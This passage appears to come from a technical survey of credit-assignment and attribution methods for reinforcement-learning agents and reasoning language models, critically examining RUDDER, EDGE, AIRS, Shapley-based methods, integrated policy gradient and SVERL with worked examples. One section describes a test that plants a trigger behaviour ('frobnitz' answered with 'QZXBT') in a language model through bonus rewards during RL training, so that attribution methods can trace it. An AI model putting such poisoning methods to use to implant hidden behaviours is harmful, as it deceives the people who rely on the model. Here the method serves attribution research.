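| Hero | 32,383 | 15,068 | Rewards for irrelevant events |
| Qbert | 28,763 | 16,631 | Overfitting to the first levels |
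| Double Dunk | −0.3 | −5.1 | Explaining away |

Arjona-Medina and colleagues state that RUDDER may not help when rewards are prompt, that LSTMs have trouble with very long sequences, and that the new rewards can be spurious. Long sequences were already a problem on Atari. To save time, they trained the LSTM on chunks of 512 steps and truncated its gradients every 128 steps, even though it was meant to bridge long delays.

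The Atari experiments also measure how well the agent learns, not how accurate the shares are. An agent can benefit from a reward for approaching the treasure even if the size of that reward is wrong. The evidence for the shares themselves is visual. In Bowling and Venture, the new rewards appear at moments that make sense to a person.

### Steps that predict the result

Guo, Wu and colleagues, in *EDGE*, set out to explain trained agents and had no need for new rewards. They assume access only to the states, actions and rewards, so the method works even when the policy network is secret. EDGE passes an episode through a recurrent network and then a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives similar outputs for similar inputs. Here it compares steps within and across episodes, as well as whole episodes. The result is one number $f_t$ for each step, from which a linear model predicts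 the final reward:

$$y = \sum_t w_t f_t + \text{noise}.$$

The importance of step $t$ is its weight $w_t$. In the main version of EDGE, the weights are the same for every episode, so step 40 is equally important in all of them. To explain a particular episode, Guo and colleagues look for steps that correlate strongly with the ones that are important overall.

They test the explanations by changing what the agent does. They take the longest unbroken run among the most important steps, replay the episode up to that run, replace the actions in it with random ones, and let the policy finish the game. If the run takes up a fraction $p_l$ of the episode and changes the final reward by a fraction $p_d$ of the largest possible change, the score is

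$$\log p_l - \log p_d,$$

and lower is better. A run of 10 steps out of 200 that changes the reward by half the maximum scores $\log(0.05/0.5) \approx -2.3$. A run of 20 steps with the same effect scores about −1.6.

EDGE had the best scores on Pong and two games with simulated robots, ahead of RUDDER, gradient-based saliency and two kinds of network with built-in explanations. Guo and colleagues then found the 30 steps that were most often important across 2,000 winning episodes and forced the agent to act randomly at those steps in new games. The table shows the change in the agent's win rate, in percentage points.

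| Game | RUDDER | Saliency | Attention | Rationale net | EDGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | −19.9 | −30.3 | −25.3 | −29.2 | −65.5 |
| You-Shall-Not-Pass | −32.5 | −29.3 | −33.9 | −30.0 | −35.1 |
| Kick-And-Defend | −21.8 | −37.9 | −41.2 | −7.1 | −43.5 |

The large difference in Pong is convincing. In the other two games, EDGE's lead over attention is smaller than the uncertainty in the results. The comparison also lacks a row for 30 randomly chosen steps, which would show how much damage random actions do regardless of when they occur.

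EDGE identifies steps that predict the final result, and the tests then check whether those steps affect it. A step can predict the result without affecting it. In lost games of Pong, EDGE highlighted the last few steps, when the agent misses the ball. Those steps predict the loss almost perfectly, but the agent may have lost the point earlier by moving to the wrong place. This is much like explaining away, because steps where the result is already obvious get credit that should go to the earlier step that decided it.

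The test measures how much random actions at a given step would reduce the reward, which isn't quite the same as how much the original actions contributed to it. If the agent can sit down permanently in the corridor, random actions at any step could lose the whole reward. If the worst it can do is pause, random actions there lose nothing, even though the recorded episode and the policy are identical in both cases.

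### Importance within one episode

Yu, Guo and colleagues, in *AIRS*, argue that EDGE's shared weights are too general for debugging, because they can't explain why a particular run failed. AIRS replaces the fixed weights with a network that computes a new weight for each step of each episode:

$$r = \sum_t \theta(x_t)\, g(x_t) + b.$$

Here $x_t$ is a recurrent network's summary of the episode up to step $t$, and $\theta$ and $g$ are two other networks. AIRS discards states that correlate weakly with the final reward, then ranks the rest by $|\theta(x_t)|$.

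This ranking uses a step's weight $\theta$ but not the value $g$ that it multiplies. A step with $\theta = 2$ and $g = 0$ adds nothing to the predicted reward, yet it ranks above a step with $\theta = 0.5$ and $g = 4$, which adds 2. The score is therefore closer to a sensitivity than to a contribution, as are the weights in EDGE. Unlike RUDDER's shares, the scores from EDGE and AIRS don't add up to the return, so we can use them to rank steps but not to work out what fraction of the reward a step accounts for.

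Yu and colleagues tested AIRS on driving, malware that changes to avoid detection, dishonest cryptocurrency mining, and attacks that spread through two kinds of computer network. They replaced the actions at the steps AIRS chose with random ones, then divided the change in reward by the change from doing the same at random steps. A ratio of 1 means the explanation is no better than guessing.

AIRS had the highest ratio in all five settings, but its lead was small in one of the network settings:

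| How the step was chosen | Average change in reward | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 1,444 | 1 |
| Smooth gradient | 1,346 | 0.932 |
| Integrated gradients | 1,393 | 0.965 |
| Attention | 1,487 | 1.030 |
| Highlights, based on the value function | 1,491 | 1.033 |
| AIRS | 1,539 | 1.066 |

The steps that AIRS chose mattered only 6.6 per cent more than random ones, and the gradient methods did slightly worse than chance. When Yu and colleagues altered six of the 15 steps in the mining task, or 30 per cent of the steps in driving, every method, including AIRS, scored below 1. They suggest that this many random actions end an episode early wherever they occur.

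Randomising each step in turn and replaying the rest of the episode is a direct way to find the most critical step. For 500 driving episodes, this search took 512,176 seconds, or nearly six days, while AIRS took 791 seconds, including training. AIRS is best seen as a fast guess at the full search's result, and the ratios show that the guess can be poor.

A guess can still be useful if someone follows it up. In one simulated network attack, AIRS highlighted a step in the middle of an episode where the agent kept attacking computers it already controlled. When Yu and colleagues replaced that action with a random one, the agent took over the whole network. This led them to two bugs in the reward function of Microsoft's CyberBattleSim. It did not penalise wasted time, and it rewarded attacks between computers the agent already controlled. Fixing both raised the success rate from 89.3 to 99.7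 per cent on one kind of network and from 80.5 to 92.5 per cent on the other. Microsoft acknowledged the findings.

The evidence from driving is weaker. After retraining on the steps that AIRS marked as critical, the agent completed all its test drives without a collision, up from 80 per cent. But Yu and colleagues don't compare this with retraining on other steps, so the extra training alone might explain the improvement.

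### Separating skill from luck

Li, Lee and Bareinboim (2026), in *Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment*, define a step's share causally. They take a recorded episode, replace some of its actions with alternatives from a baseline policy, and replay it in a simulator. The replay reuses the original random events until its state or action differs from the original, then draws new ones. The effect of the replacement is the recorded return minus the replay's return.

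The effect of replacing an action can depend on which other actions have already been replaced. Li and colleagues therefore use the Shapley value, which averages an action's effect over all orders in which the actions could be replaced.

The main example separates skill from luck. The agent's first action selects one of two branches. On the skill branch, the last action determines whether the reward is 1 or 0. On the luck branch, the reward is 1 or 0 with equal probability, whatever the agent does. Suppose an agent acting at random takes the skill branch and gets a reward of 1. Replacing its first action with a new random one lowers the expected return from 1 to 0.75, while replacing the last action, or both, lowers it to 0.5.

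| Order of replacement | Effect of the first action | Effect of the last action |
|---|---|---|
| First, then last | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Last, then first | 0 | 0.5 |
| Average (the share) | 0.125 | 0.375 |

Q-values would give the first action no credit beyond the policy's average return, since an agent that acts at random earns 0.5 on average in either branch. The Shapley value gives the first action credit for making the skilful last action possible.

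On the luck branch, the last action should get no credit. Li and colleagues report that only the advantage and their own method gave it none, and they list RUDDER among the methods that credit actions that have no effect. That criticism applies to RUDDER's learned network, not its formula. With exact Q-values, the expected return on the luck branch is 0.5 both before and after the last action, so the difference, which is the action's credit, is 0.

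The method doesn't remove all luck from a single episode, either. If the agent wins on the luck branch and the replay reuses the same coin toss, the first action gets a share of 0.25, twice its share for a win by skill. If the agent loses, the share is −0.25. These shares average to 0, which is the correct credit for choosing the luck branch, but neither episode gives that value on its own.

In training, the method works best when rewards are noisy and few actions matter. In a task with 100 steps, only the first action affected the final reward, and every reward had random noise ten times as large as that effect. An agent trained on the new shares succeeded in all runs, while REINFORCE, a simple policy-gradient algorithm, succeeded in about 58 per cent and PPO in about 5 per cent. In the skill-and-luck task without noise, several other methods did as well or better.

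Another task required up to 25 correct actions in a row, and at each step the agent could instead take a smaller immediate reward. All methods started with one recorded success. Only the new method, combined with a scheme for replaying important episodes, worked beyond ten steps. It needed fewer episodes than the others, but each episode required 16 simulated replays, so it didn't save computation overall.

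These shares are causal relative to the baseline policy, as Li and colleagues show with a small grid in which an agent has to collect a key, open a door and reach a goal, which it does in 13 steps. If the baseline agent acts at random, every step gets a similar share, because a random agent would probably fail at any of them. If the baseline agent already walks towards the goal but ignores walls, the steps after the door get almost nothing, and the credit goes to taking the key, opening the door and moving around the first room.

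For training, Li and colleagues use the agent's own policy as the baseline, so an action that helped cause the reward can receive no share of it. In the bell example, the agent always picks up the key after the bell rings. Replacing the pick-up with another draw from the same policy gives the same action, so its share is 0. The bell can't receive a share because it isn't an action.

| Version of the corridor | Step | Optimal RUDDER share | Counterfactual Shapley, own policy as baseline |
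|---|---|---|---|
| Agent takes the key at random | Start | 0.5 | 0 |
| | Pick-up | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Agent takes the key after a bell | Start | 0.5 | 0 |
| | Bell | 0.5 | 0 |
| | Pick-up | 0 | 0 |

With a baseline that takes the key half the time regardless of the bell, the pick-up would get 0.5. An explanation should therefore state which baseline it uses. The method also needs a simulator that can restart from any state, so it can't be used on most records of real events. It assumes that random events at different steps are independent.

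### Asking a language model what mattered

In *Beyond Temporal Proximity*, Corcoll, Wei and Gilligan-Lee (2026) give a record of the episode to a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, and ask it which earlier events explain each important outcome and how strongly, as a weight from 0 to 1. They call this an explanatory world model. A simple program then divides the reward among the named events in proportion to their weights. The method uses neither a trained predictor nor a simulator.

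The program can repeat this process, because an event that explains the reward may itself be explained by earlier events. In one episode of Crafter, a game about gathering materials and making tools, the agent earned 4 points at the end for collecting wood, making a wooden sword and collecting stone. The first round moved the 4 points to those three achievements. The next round kept the total at 4 but moved some of the points further back, to placing a table and making a pickaxe, which the agent had to do before it could make the sword and collect the stone.

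Corcoll and colleagues compared this method with PPO and LaRe, an earlier method that uses a language model to help define a new reward. In Crafter, with a single reward at the end of each episode, PPO hardly improved on random play. The new method and LaRe earned similar rewards when episodes lasted at most 150 steps, but with a limit of 1,000 steps the new method earned about twice as much as LaRe.

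WordCraft, a game of combining ingredients, provides better evidence about the explanations because the true recipes are known. On the harder version, agents trained with the language model's explanations did almost as well as agents trained with the true dependencies, while PPO and LaRe learned very little. The language model must therefore have identified most of the necessary steps, or at least enough for the agents to learn from.

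The results for recommending videos and other media are harder to interpret. In a simulation in which bored users leave, a rule produced by the language model raised the average return from 3.77 to 6.74, and a stricter version raised it to 13.25. The rule blocked recommendations of videos that were too similar to recent ones. Corcoll and colleagues point out that the improvement came from this blocking and isn't evidence that redistributing rewards has the same effect.

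At a large streaming service, the trained system reproduced 3.75 times as many of the recommendations in a historical log as the system it started from. No users saw the new recommendations. The reward was the number of later events that the language model connected to a recommendation, so the language model's output effectively determined both the goal and the assignment of credit.

The method does not check whether the named events were causes. One version of the prompt has the language model consider whether the outcome would have been less likely without an event, but the method does not test this by removing the event and replaying the episode. The answer depends on the language model's prior knowledge of keys, doors and pickaxes. When Corcoll and colleagues hid the film names in a recommendation task, the method did worse. It also performed poorly on videos identified only by number.

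Its errors therefore differ from those of a trained predictor. Suppose the door at the end of the corridor gives a reward to every agent, with or without a key. RUDDER's network would be trained on episodes of both kinds and could learn that the key makes no difference. A language model given only one episode, in which an agent takes a key, opens a door and earns a reward, would probably credit the key.

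## Attributing outcomes that cannot be differentiated

Assigning part of the reward to picking up the key doesn't show what inside the agent's network led it to do so. A gradient-based answer requires differentiating the reward with respect to something in the network, but the reward at the door is either 0 or 1, so it has no useful derivative. Language models that reason in text pose the same problem. They write an answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and a checker then marks it right or wrong. Neither the choice of a token nor the mark has a useful derivative.

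The average reward over many attempts usually has a gradient, even when the reward for each attempt is either 0 or 1. A small change inside the policy makes some attempts slightly more likely and others slightly less likely, so the average changes smoothly.

### The score-function identity

Let $h$ be an activation in the policy network, $\tau$ a complete episode, $p(\tau; h)$ its probability and $R(\tau)$ its reward. The expected reward is a sum over all possible episodes, and its derivative is

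$$\frac{\partial}{\partial h}\sum_\tau p(\tau;h)\,R(\tau) = \sum_\tau p(\tau;h)\,\frac{\partial \log p(\tau;h)}{\partial h}\,R(\tau) = \mathbb{E}\left[R(\tau)\,\frac{\partial \log p(\tau;h)}{\partial h}\right].$$

The middle step uses the fact that the derivative of $p$ equals $p$ times the derivative of $\log p$. This turns the sum back into an average, which we can estimate by running the agent and recording what happens.

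The probability of an episode is a product of the policy's action probabilities and the world's transition probabilities. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum, and the world's terms disappear from the derivative because they don't contain $h$:

$$\frac{\partial}{\partial h}\,\mathbb{E}[R] = \mathbb{E}\left[R(\tau)\sum_t \frac{\partial}{\partial h}\log \pi(a_t \mid s_t; h)\right].$$

The world still determines which episodes occur, but we never differentiate the world or the reward. If we replace $h$ with the network's weights, we get the policy gradient that the training algorithm REINFORCE uses. *Gradient Estimation Using Stochastic Computation Graphs* (Schulman et al., 2015) proves a general version that makes no assumption about what the variable represents. We can therefore use the same method for attribution by freezing the weights and differentiating with respect to an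 activation.

If the reward depends directly on $h$, the general version adds a second term for that dependence. The variable must also be inside the policy. "Holds key" is a feature of the world, so the transition probabilities depend on it. An estimate that left them out would measure only the key's effect on the agent's actions, which is 0 in the corridor.

### One activation, two answers

Suppose an activation $h = 2$ makes the agent pick up the key with probability $\sigma(2) = 0.881$. The agent then walks to the door as before, so its success rate is also 0.881. To estimate the derivative of the success rate with respect to $h$, we multiply the derivative of each episode's log-probability by its reward and average over episodes. The product is $(1 - 0.881) \times 1 = 0.119$ in a successful episode and 0 in a failed one, because the reward is 0. The average is $0.881 \times 0.119 = 0.105$,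 which is the exact derivative. The 20 corridor steps contribute nothing, because $h$ doesn't affect the probability of walking.

Multiplying the gradient by the activation gives a score of 0.21. But setting $h$ to 0 would lower the success rate from 0.881 to 0.5, a drop of 0.381. Integrating the gradient from 0 to 2 recovers the whole drop:

$$2\int_0^1 \sigma'(2\alpha)\,d\alpha = \sigma(2) - \sigma(0) = 0.381.$$

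To estimate this integral from samples, we have to run the agent again at every point of the path. At $\alpha = 0.5$, for instance, the activation is 1, and the average has to be over the episodes that an agent with this activation would produce. It's tempting to save time by reusing the episodes from the unaltered agent and recomputing only the log-probabilities. These are the scores that each approach gives with unlimited samples:

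| Calculation | Score |
|---|---|
| Gradient times activation | 0.210 |
| Integral, new episodes at every point | 0.381 |
| Integral, original episodes reused, weighted by reward | 0.499 |
| Integral, original episodes reused, weighted by reward minus its average | 0.210 |

The last row is the same as the first, so taking the integral made no difference. Subtracting the average reward leaves the expected gradient unchanged if the episodes come from the policy we are differentiating, but not if they come from a different one.

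Training has the same requirement. *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes policy gradients as needing new trajectories after every update, with importance weights to correct for older ones. An importance weight is an episode's probability under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one. Over a long episode, this ratio is a product of hundreds of factors, so a few episodes can dominate the average.

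### Integrated policy gradient

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting and Controlling LLM Reasoning through Integrated Policy Gradient*, apply this combination to language models. Their score for component $i$ is

$$\mathrm{IPG}_i = \sum_{t=1}^{T}(h_{t,i}-h'_{t,i})\int_0^1 \mathbb{E}_\tau\!\left[\frac{\partial}{\partial h_{t,i}}\log\pi\big(a_t \mid s_t;\, h'_t+\alpha(h_t-h'_t)\big)\,A(s_t,a_t)\right]d\alpha.$$

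Here $a_t$ is the token at step $t$, $s_t$ is the text before it, $h_t$ is the vector of activations, $h'_t$ is a baseline of zeros and $A$ is the advantage. The method gives each component one score, averaged over a set of questions, and Li and colleagues select the components with the highest scores.

The components are neurons and sparse features. Neurons here are single coordinates of the residual stream, the vector that a transformer passes from layer to layer. Sparse features come from a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that rewrites this vector as a list 16 times as long, with only 32 entries active at once.

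The proof behind the method uses new trajectories at every point of the path, as the identity requires. The working formula is less clear, because it uses trajectories from the policy with no indication that the activations have been scaled, and no resampling step is listed in the published algorithm. If the program reuses the original answers, its scores have the fault shown in the last two rows of the table above. A proposal on the Alignment Forum, *circuit discovery through chain of thought using policy*, combines the same two methods and explicitly samples new text from the altered model at each point, but its author had not implemented it.

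The formula for $h_t$ also omits the direct effect that an activation can have on later tokens through attention. It contains only the log-probability of the token at step $t$, so it accounts for the activation's effect on that token and, through the advantage, on whatever follows from the token. Suppose a model stores a carried digit in an activation while writing "so", which it would have written anyway, and uses the digit three tokens later. The formula gives that activation a score of 0 even if the answer depends on it.

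Schulman and colleagues' theorem includes a term for every random choice that the activation can influence directly, so the correct sum runs over token $t$ and all later tokens. Li and colleagues' proof starts with the log-probability of the whole trajectory, which includes these terms, but drops them when it splits the sum into steps. A program that adds up all the log-probabilities before differentiating would include them, so the code may contain terms that the formula omits.

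Li and colleagues state that the scores add up to the difference in expected reward between the original activations and the baseline, a property called completeness. This property holds only if the calculation uses resampling and includes the effects through attention.

### Amplifying and removing the selected components

To test their scores, Li and colleagues multiplied the selected components by a factor above 1 to amplify them, or by 0 to remove them, while the model was writing its answer. They measured how many questions the model then answered correctly. The main models were Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The benchmarks were GSM8K (school arithmetic problems), MATH-500 and AIME 2024 (harder mathematics) and GPQA-Diamond (multiple-choice science).

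The comparison methods included choosing neurons at random, choosing those with the largest activations, and choosing "reasoning neurons" that are active on words linked to arithmetic. These are the percentages of correct answers for Qwen:

| Components chosen by | GSM8K, amplified | MATH-500, amplified | AIME, amplified | GSM8K, removed | MATH-500, removed | GPQA, removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
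| No change to the model | 82.4 | 63.0 | 10.0 | 82.4 | 63.0 | 24.8 |
| Random | 82.9 | 63.2 | 16.7 | 79.2 | 59.8 | 27.8 |
| Activation size | 82.6 | 63.4 | 20.0 | 67.8 | 39.8 | 15.2 |
| Reasoning neurons | 82.3 | 62.2 | 13.3 | 74.8 | 58.0 | 15.2 |
| Integrated policy gradient, neurons | 84.6 | 65.8 | 20.0 | 10.7 | 25.0 | 12.1 |
| Integrated policy gradient, sparse features | 84.8 | 66.0 | 20.0 | 81.7 | 28.8 | 20.2 |

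The selected neurons matter to the model's answers: removing them reduced accuracy on GSM8K from 82.4 to 10.7 per cent, while removing the most active neurons reduced it only to 67.8 per cent.

It's less clear that the selected neurons matter to reasoning in particular. GPQA questions have four options, so guessing would score about 25 per cent, which is what the unaltered Qwen scores. Without the selected neurons, Qwen scores 12.1 per cent and Llama scores 0. A model that had merely stopped reasoning could still guess, so the altered models must often have failed to give a usable answer. Li and colleagues attribute the steep declines to neurons that serve several purposes. Testing the altered models on text that needs no reasoning would help to show whether the damage is specific to reasoning.

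Amplification had much smaller effects. Accuracy on AIME rose from 10 to 20 per cent, which is three more correct answers out of 30, and amplifying the most active neurons gave the same improvement. With Llama, amplifying the highest-scoring neurons did worse than amplifying the most active neurons on MATH-500 (42.4 against 43.0 per cent) and slightly worse than amplifying random neurons on GPQA (27.3 against 27.8 per cent).

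Li and colleagues also compared integrated policy gradient with methods that attribute the log-probability of the answer tokens while keeping Qwen's text fixed. Amplifying the neurons selected by ordinary integrated gradients gave 82.9 per cent on GSM8K, compared with 83.5 for a Shapley-value method, 83.6 for a version of layer-wise relevance propagation for transformers, and 84.6 for integrated policy gradient. Integrated policy gradient scored highest on all four benchmarks, but the comparison changes both the target and the method, so it can't show how much the outcome signal contributed.

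A further experiment removed only the path integral. Plain policy gradients gave 64.6 per cent on MATH-500 and 16.7 on AIME, while the integrated version gave 65.8 and 20.0, a gain of six problems on MATH-500 and one on AIME. Theory doesn't obviously predict even this small a gain. In the example with $h = 2$, amplifying the activation by 10 per cent raises the success rate by 0.019, and the plain gradient predicts 0.021. The integral describes what happens when the activation falls to 0, so removing the activation would have tested it better. Li and colleagues suggest that integration also reduces noise, which could explain the improvement.

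Some of the selected neurons seem to have a general role. Neurons chosen on MATH-500 raised GSM8K accuracy to 83.8 per cent. Neurons chosen in Qwen raised GSM8K accuracy from 75.2 to 78.0 per cent in a related model trained on another model's reasoning. A larger model, Qwen3-14B, improved from 73.6 to 76.0 per cent on MATH-500.

The reward can also be something other than correctness, such as the length of the answer, which Li and colleagues used in one experiment. Increasing the scaling factor on the selected neurons from 0.5 to 2 shortened the average answer from 2,777 to 1,795 tokens, while accuracy rose from 73.2 to 78.9 per cent. This shows some control over length, but the direction is puzzling, because the paper's formula gives higher rewards to longer answers, so amplifying the highest-scoring neurons should have made answers longer. The paper also mentions rewards that favour short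 answers, which would fit the result better.

### Why long episodes make the scores noisy

The identity gives the right gradient on average, but an estimate from a single episode can be very inaccurate. It multiplies every action's gradient by the same final reward, even if the action did not affect that reward. *Evolution Strategies as a Scalable Alternative to Reinforcement Learning* (Salimans, Ho et al., 2017) shows that when each action is only weakly related to the return, the variance of the estimate grows almost in proportion to the number of steps. This is much slower than the exponential growth that can occur with gradients through the dynamics, but it soon becomes a problem.

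For example, suppose a neuron influences every token in an answer. Each token is a choice between two equally likely options, with log-probability derivatives of 0.5 and −0.5, and only one token determines whether the answer is right. The true gradient is 0.25 however long the answer is. The table shows how much estimates from a single answer vary around this value.

| What multiplies each token's gradient | Average estimate | Standard deviation, 11 tokens | Standard deviation, 1,001 tokens |
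|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | 0.25 | 1.1 | 11.2 |
| Reward minus its average | 0.25 | 0.8 | 7.9 |
| Exact advantage of each token | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |

Even with the average subtracted, reducing the standard error to a tenth of the true gradient would take 100,000 answers of 1,001 tokens. The noise is usually less extreme in real language models, because they give many of their tokens a probability close to 1, and the gradients for those tokens are small.

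Subtracting a baseline from the reward doesn't change the average estimate, because $\partial \log \pi/\partial h$ averages to 0 under the policy. *Group Policy Gradient* (2025) states that, in training, the baseline can depend on anything that came before the action, and that the value function is a nearly optimal choice. It can be a poor choice when one action decides the whole outcome. In the example with $h = 2$, subtracting the average reward of 0.881 increases the standard deviation from 0.04 to 0.25, because the rare failures then produce very large estimates.

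Exact advantages remove the noise in the table because irrelevant tokens have an advantage of 0. But they require an accurate value function, so any errors in its predictions become errors in the attribution.

Language-model training often uses no value function. Instead, it samples several answers to the same question and compares their rewards. As *ARCA* (2026) explains, every token in an answer then gets the same advantage. This is the case in the second row of the table.

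Li and colleagues use a version of this called GRPO, which computes the advantage by subtracting the group's average reward from each reward and dividing by the group's standard deviation. Their groups contain three or five answers, and they use ten points along the path. *DLER* (2025) shows that advantages normalised in this way are biased for any finite group. With groups of three and right-or-wrong rewards, the $h = 2$ example gives an expected gradient of 0.148 instead of 0.105. About 69 per cent of the groups give no information because all three episodes succeed or all fail. The scores also no longer add up to a difference in success rate, since the division changes their units.

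Li and colleagues avoid most ties in their main experiments by using a reward model, a network that gives each answer a graded score. The attribution then explains that score, which may not reflect whether the answer is correct. They also average over questions. They blame high variance for the weak results with 10 questions or fewer, whereas 50 questions gave almost the same GSM8K accuracy as 500. Averaging helps find neurons that matter in general, but it doesn't make the attribution scores for a single answer reliable.

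Salimans and colleagues keep the variance of the gradient estimate from growing with episode length by adding random noise to the policy's weights once, at the start of an episode, and relating that noise to the return. Adding noise to activations in the same way could work for a few of them, but it becomes inefficient for thousands because the return doesn't show which of the simultaneous changes mattered. According to the Alignment Forum proposal, rerunning many attempts with and without a neuron might also be less noisy than the gradient. That requires a separate experiment for each neuron, while the gradient scores all of them from the same samples.

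### Tracing behaviour back to training

The same gradients can also help identify which recorded attempts, or rollouts, taught a model to behave in a certain way. Rollouts are harder to trace than ordinary training examples because each one changes the policy, which then produces different data. *A Snapshot of Influence* (Hu, Wu et al., 2025) therefore scores records within a single round of training, by how well each record's gradient aligns with the gradient of either an action's log-probability or an estimate of the return. In the paper's experiments, the records that most harmed learning had inaccurate advantage estimates, often with the wrong sign.

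*Which Rollout Taught It That?* (Nautiyal, 2026) tests this kind of attribution on a behaviour with a known cause. Its test system, BehaviorTrace, trains Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct to answer the made-up word "frobnitz" with another made-up word, "QZXBT". After a short supervised warm-up, the model trains for 1,000 GRPO steps. During the first 200, a randomly chosen half of the rollouts can earn a large bonus for containing "QZXBT". The attribution methods should identify the rollouts that received this bonus. In an earlier, closely matched experiment, removing such rollouts and retraining weakened the behaviour in all three runs, while removing the same number of other rollouts had no effect.

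The methods rank rollouts by how closely their gradients match the gradient for producing "QZXBT". As a control, Nautiyal ranked them by the size of their gradients alone, without using the behaviour at all. Precision is the proportion of the selected rollouts that had really received the bonus:

| Method | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient similarity (cosine) | 0.404 | 0.383 | 0.421 |
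| Similarity summed over checkpoints (TracInCP) | 0.402 | 0.392 | 0.413 |
| Gradient size only | 0.422 | 0.396 | 0.385 |
| Chance | 0.094 | 0.094 | 0.086 |

Gradient size did as well as similarity or better in two of the three runs, although similarity scored well above chance. GRPO produces no gradient when all the answers in a group earn the same reward. The bonus made rewards differ, so the steps with the bonus had larger gradients regardless of which behaviour it encouraged. The test also gave every rollout in a training step the same gradient, so it could identify steps but not individual rollouts. Among the early steps that produced any gradient, every method performed close to chance.

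Nautiyal then computed separate gradients for newly generated rollouts and controlled for fluency, because by then the model assigned low probability to answers without the planted word. Each method was scored by how often it ranked an answer with the planted behaviour above one without it, where 0.5 is chance. Gradient direction scored 0.486, 0.624 and 0.629 in the three runs, and gradient size scored 0.726, 0.524 and 0.737. On a new set of answers from the second model, the score for direction fell from 0.624 to 0.526, which was no longer distinguishable from chance.

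The only consistent result was that the gradient of the planted word itself aligned, in all three runs, with a target built from places where the word occurred in real answers. The signal seems to get lost when the gradients of a few important tokens are averaged with those of the other tokens in a long answer, much as in the variance example.

These results don't show that attribution inside a fixed model fails. Integrated policy gradient doesn't have to reconstruct how the model learned, and researchers can check its scores by removing a component and running the model again. Gradient size also confounds these scores differently, since a question with more varied rewards can count for more in the average but doesn't automatically favour one neuron over another. The more obvious confound is activation size, because the formula multiplies each gradient by the activation. Li and colleagues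 used activation size as a control, and their method beat it easily when they removed neurons from Qwen on GSM8K, but not always when they amplified them.

Two of Nautiyal's warnings still apply. A method based on sampled answers needs repeated runs with new samples, and Li and colleagues' main accuracy tables don't report variation across such runs. It also needs a control that leaves out the target. For integrated policy gradient, one could shuffle the rewards among the answers and repeat the calculation. If the same neurons still scored highest, their scores would reflect their general influence on the text rather than their contribution to getting the answer right.

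## Withholding inputs and rerunning the task

A more direct way to find out whether a late reward depends on an input is to hide the input from the policy, run the episode to its end and measure how much the return changes. This requires no derivatives of the policy, the environment or the reward. The measured change includes the effects of any later states and actions that can change in response. However, each measurement takes at least one new run of the task, and usually many.

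### Dividing the return among the features

Hiding one feature at a time can mislead when features can substitute for each other. Beechey and colleagues give the example of a parliament with 100 members, in which two parties have 49 seats each and a third has 2. Any two parties form a majority. A bill that all three support still passes if any one party withdraws, so testing the parties one at a time would suggest that none matters.

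The Shapley value avoids this problem by adding the parties one at a time, in every possible order, and averaging the change each one makes. The second party to join always turns a defeat into a victory. Each party is second in a third of the orders, so each scores 1/3.

For a policy, the features take the place of the parties. Let $F$ be the set of all features, and let $v(C)$ be the expected return when the policy can see only the features in $C$. The score of feature $i$ is

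$$\phi_i = \sum_{C \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|C|!\,(|F|-|C|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\big[v(C \cup \{i\}) - v(C)\big].$$

The fraction is the proportion of orders in which exactly the features in $C$ come before feature $i$. The scores add up to $v(F) - v(\varnothing)$, the difference between the return with every feature visible and the return with none. Features that always make the same difference get the same score, and a feature that never makes a difference gets 0. This is the only formula that has these properties and also meets a condition about combining games. The properties don't determine $v$, so the researcher still has to decide how a policy acts when it can't see a feature.

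Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2023), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, let the agent act as if it could be in any of the states that share the visible features:

$$\pi_C(a \mid s) = \mathbb{E}\big[\pi(a \mid S) \,\big|\, S_C = s_C\big].$$

The average covers the states that the agent normally visits, weighted by how often it visits them. The method, SVERL (Shapley Values for Explaining Reinforcement Learning), has a local outcome score, calculated with features hidden only in the state we want to explain, and a global one, calculated with features hidden throughout the episode.

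### A gridworld with two coordinates

In one of their examples, an agent starts on square 1 or on square 2, immediately to its right. Above square 2 are square 3, square 4 and a goal, in that order. The agent loses 1 point per move, even if it hits a wall and stays where it was, and gains 10 points for reaching the goal. The policy moves right from square 1 and up from the other squares, so the return from square 1 is $10 - 4 = 6$.

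Half of all episodes include square 1, and every episode includes squares 2, 3 and 4. The agent therefore spends 1/7 of its time on square 1 and 2/7 on each of the others. With both coordinates hidden on square 1, it moves right with probability 1/7 and otherwise moves up into a wall. It needs seven attempts on average to leave, plus three more moves to reach the goal, which brings the return down to 0. If it can see only $y$, it could be on square 1 or 2, so it moves right with probability 1/3. The $x$-coordinate alone identifies square 1, because the agent never visits the only other square in that column.

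| Visible on square 1 | Probability of moving right | Return, hidden on every visit | Return, hidden on the first attempt only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both coordinates | 1 | 6 | 6 |
| $x$ only | 1 | 6 | 6 |
| $y$ only | 1/3 | 4 | 5.33 |
| Neither | 1/7 | 0 | 5.14 |

The local scores use the third column:

$$\phi_x = \tfrac12\big[(6-0)+(6-4)\big] = 4, \qquad \phi_y = \tfrac12\big[(4-0)+(6-6)\big] = 2.$$

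Hiding a feature in one state means hiding it every time the agent is in that state, not just at one time step. For the local score, we hide the coordinates again each time the agent bumps into the wall and retries. If we hid them only on the first attempt, as in the last column, the scores would be 0.76 for $x$ and 0.10 for $y$, making $x$ about eight times as important as $y$ instead of twice.

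On square 2, $x$ has a local score of 0.33 and $y$ has −0.17. Seeing only $y$ makes the agent more likely to move right, which is correct on square 1 but hits a wall on square 2.

When the coordinates are hidden throughout the task, the global scores, averaged over the states the agent visits, are 1.43 for $x$ and 0.64 for $y$. Global scores are better for deciding whether a sensor is worth having. In a long task, an agent that would fail without a speed sensor might still do almost as well when the reading is hidden in only one state, because it can correct its course a moment later.

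Beechey and colleagues prove that the scores for behaviour always average 0 over the same states, so that average would be useless. The action probabilities average out to the same overall frequencies whichever features are visible. Outcome scores don't cancel in this way.

A plausible explanation for a score is not evidence that the score is right. In 2023, Beechey and colleagues reported that a taxi's $y$-coordinate contributed more to its return than its $x$-coordinate, and gave the risk of trying to pick up a passenger in the wrong place as the reason. They later reported that they had accidentally swapped the two scores.

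### Learning the scores with neural networks

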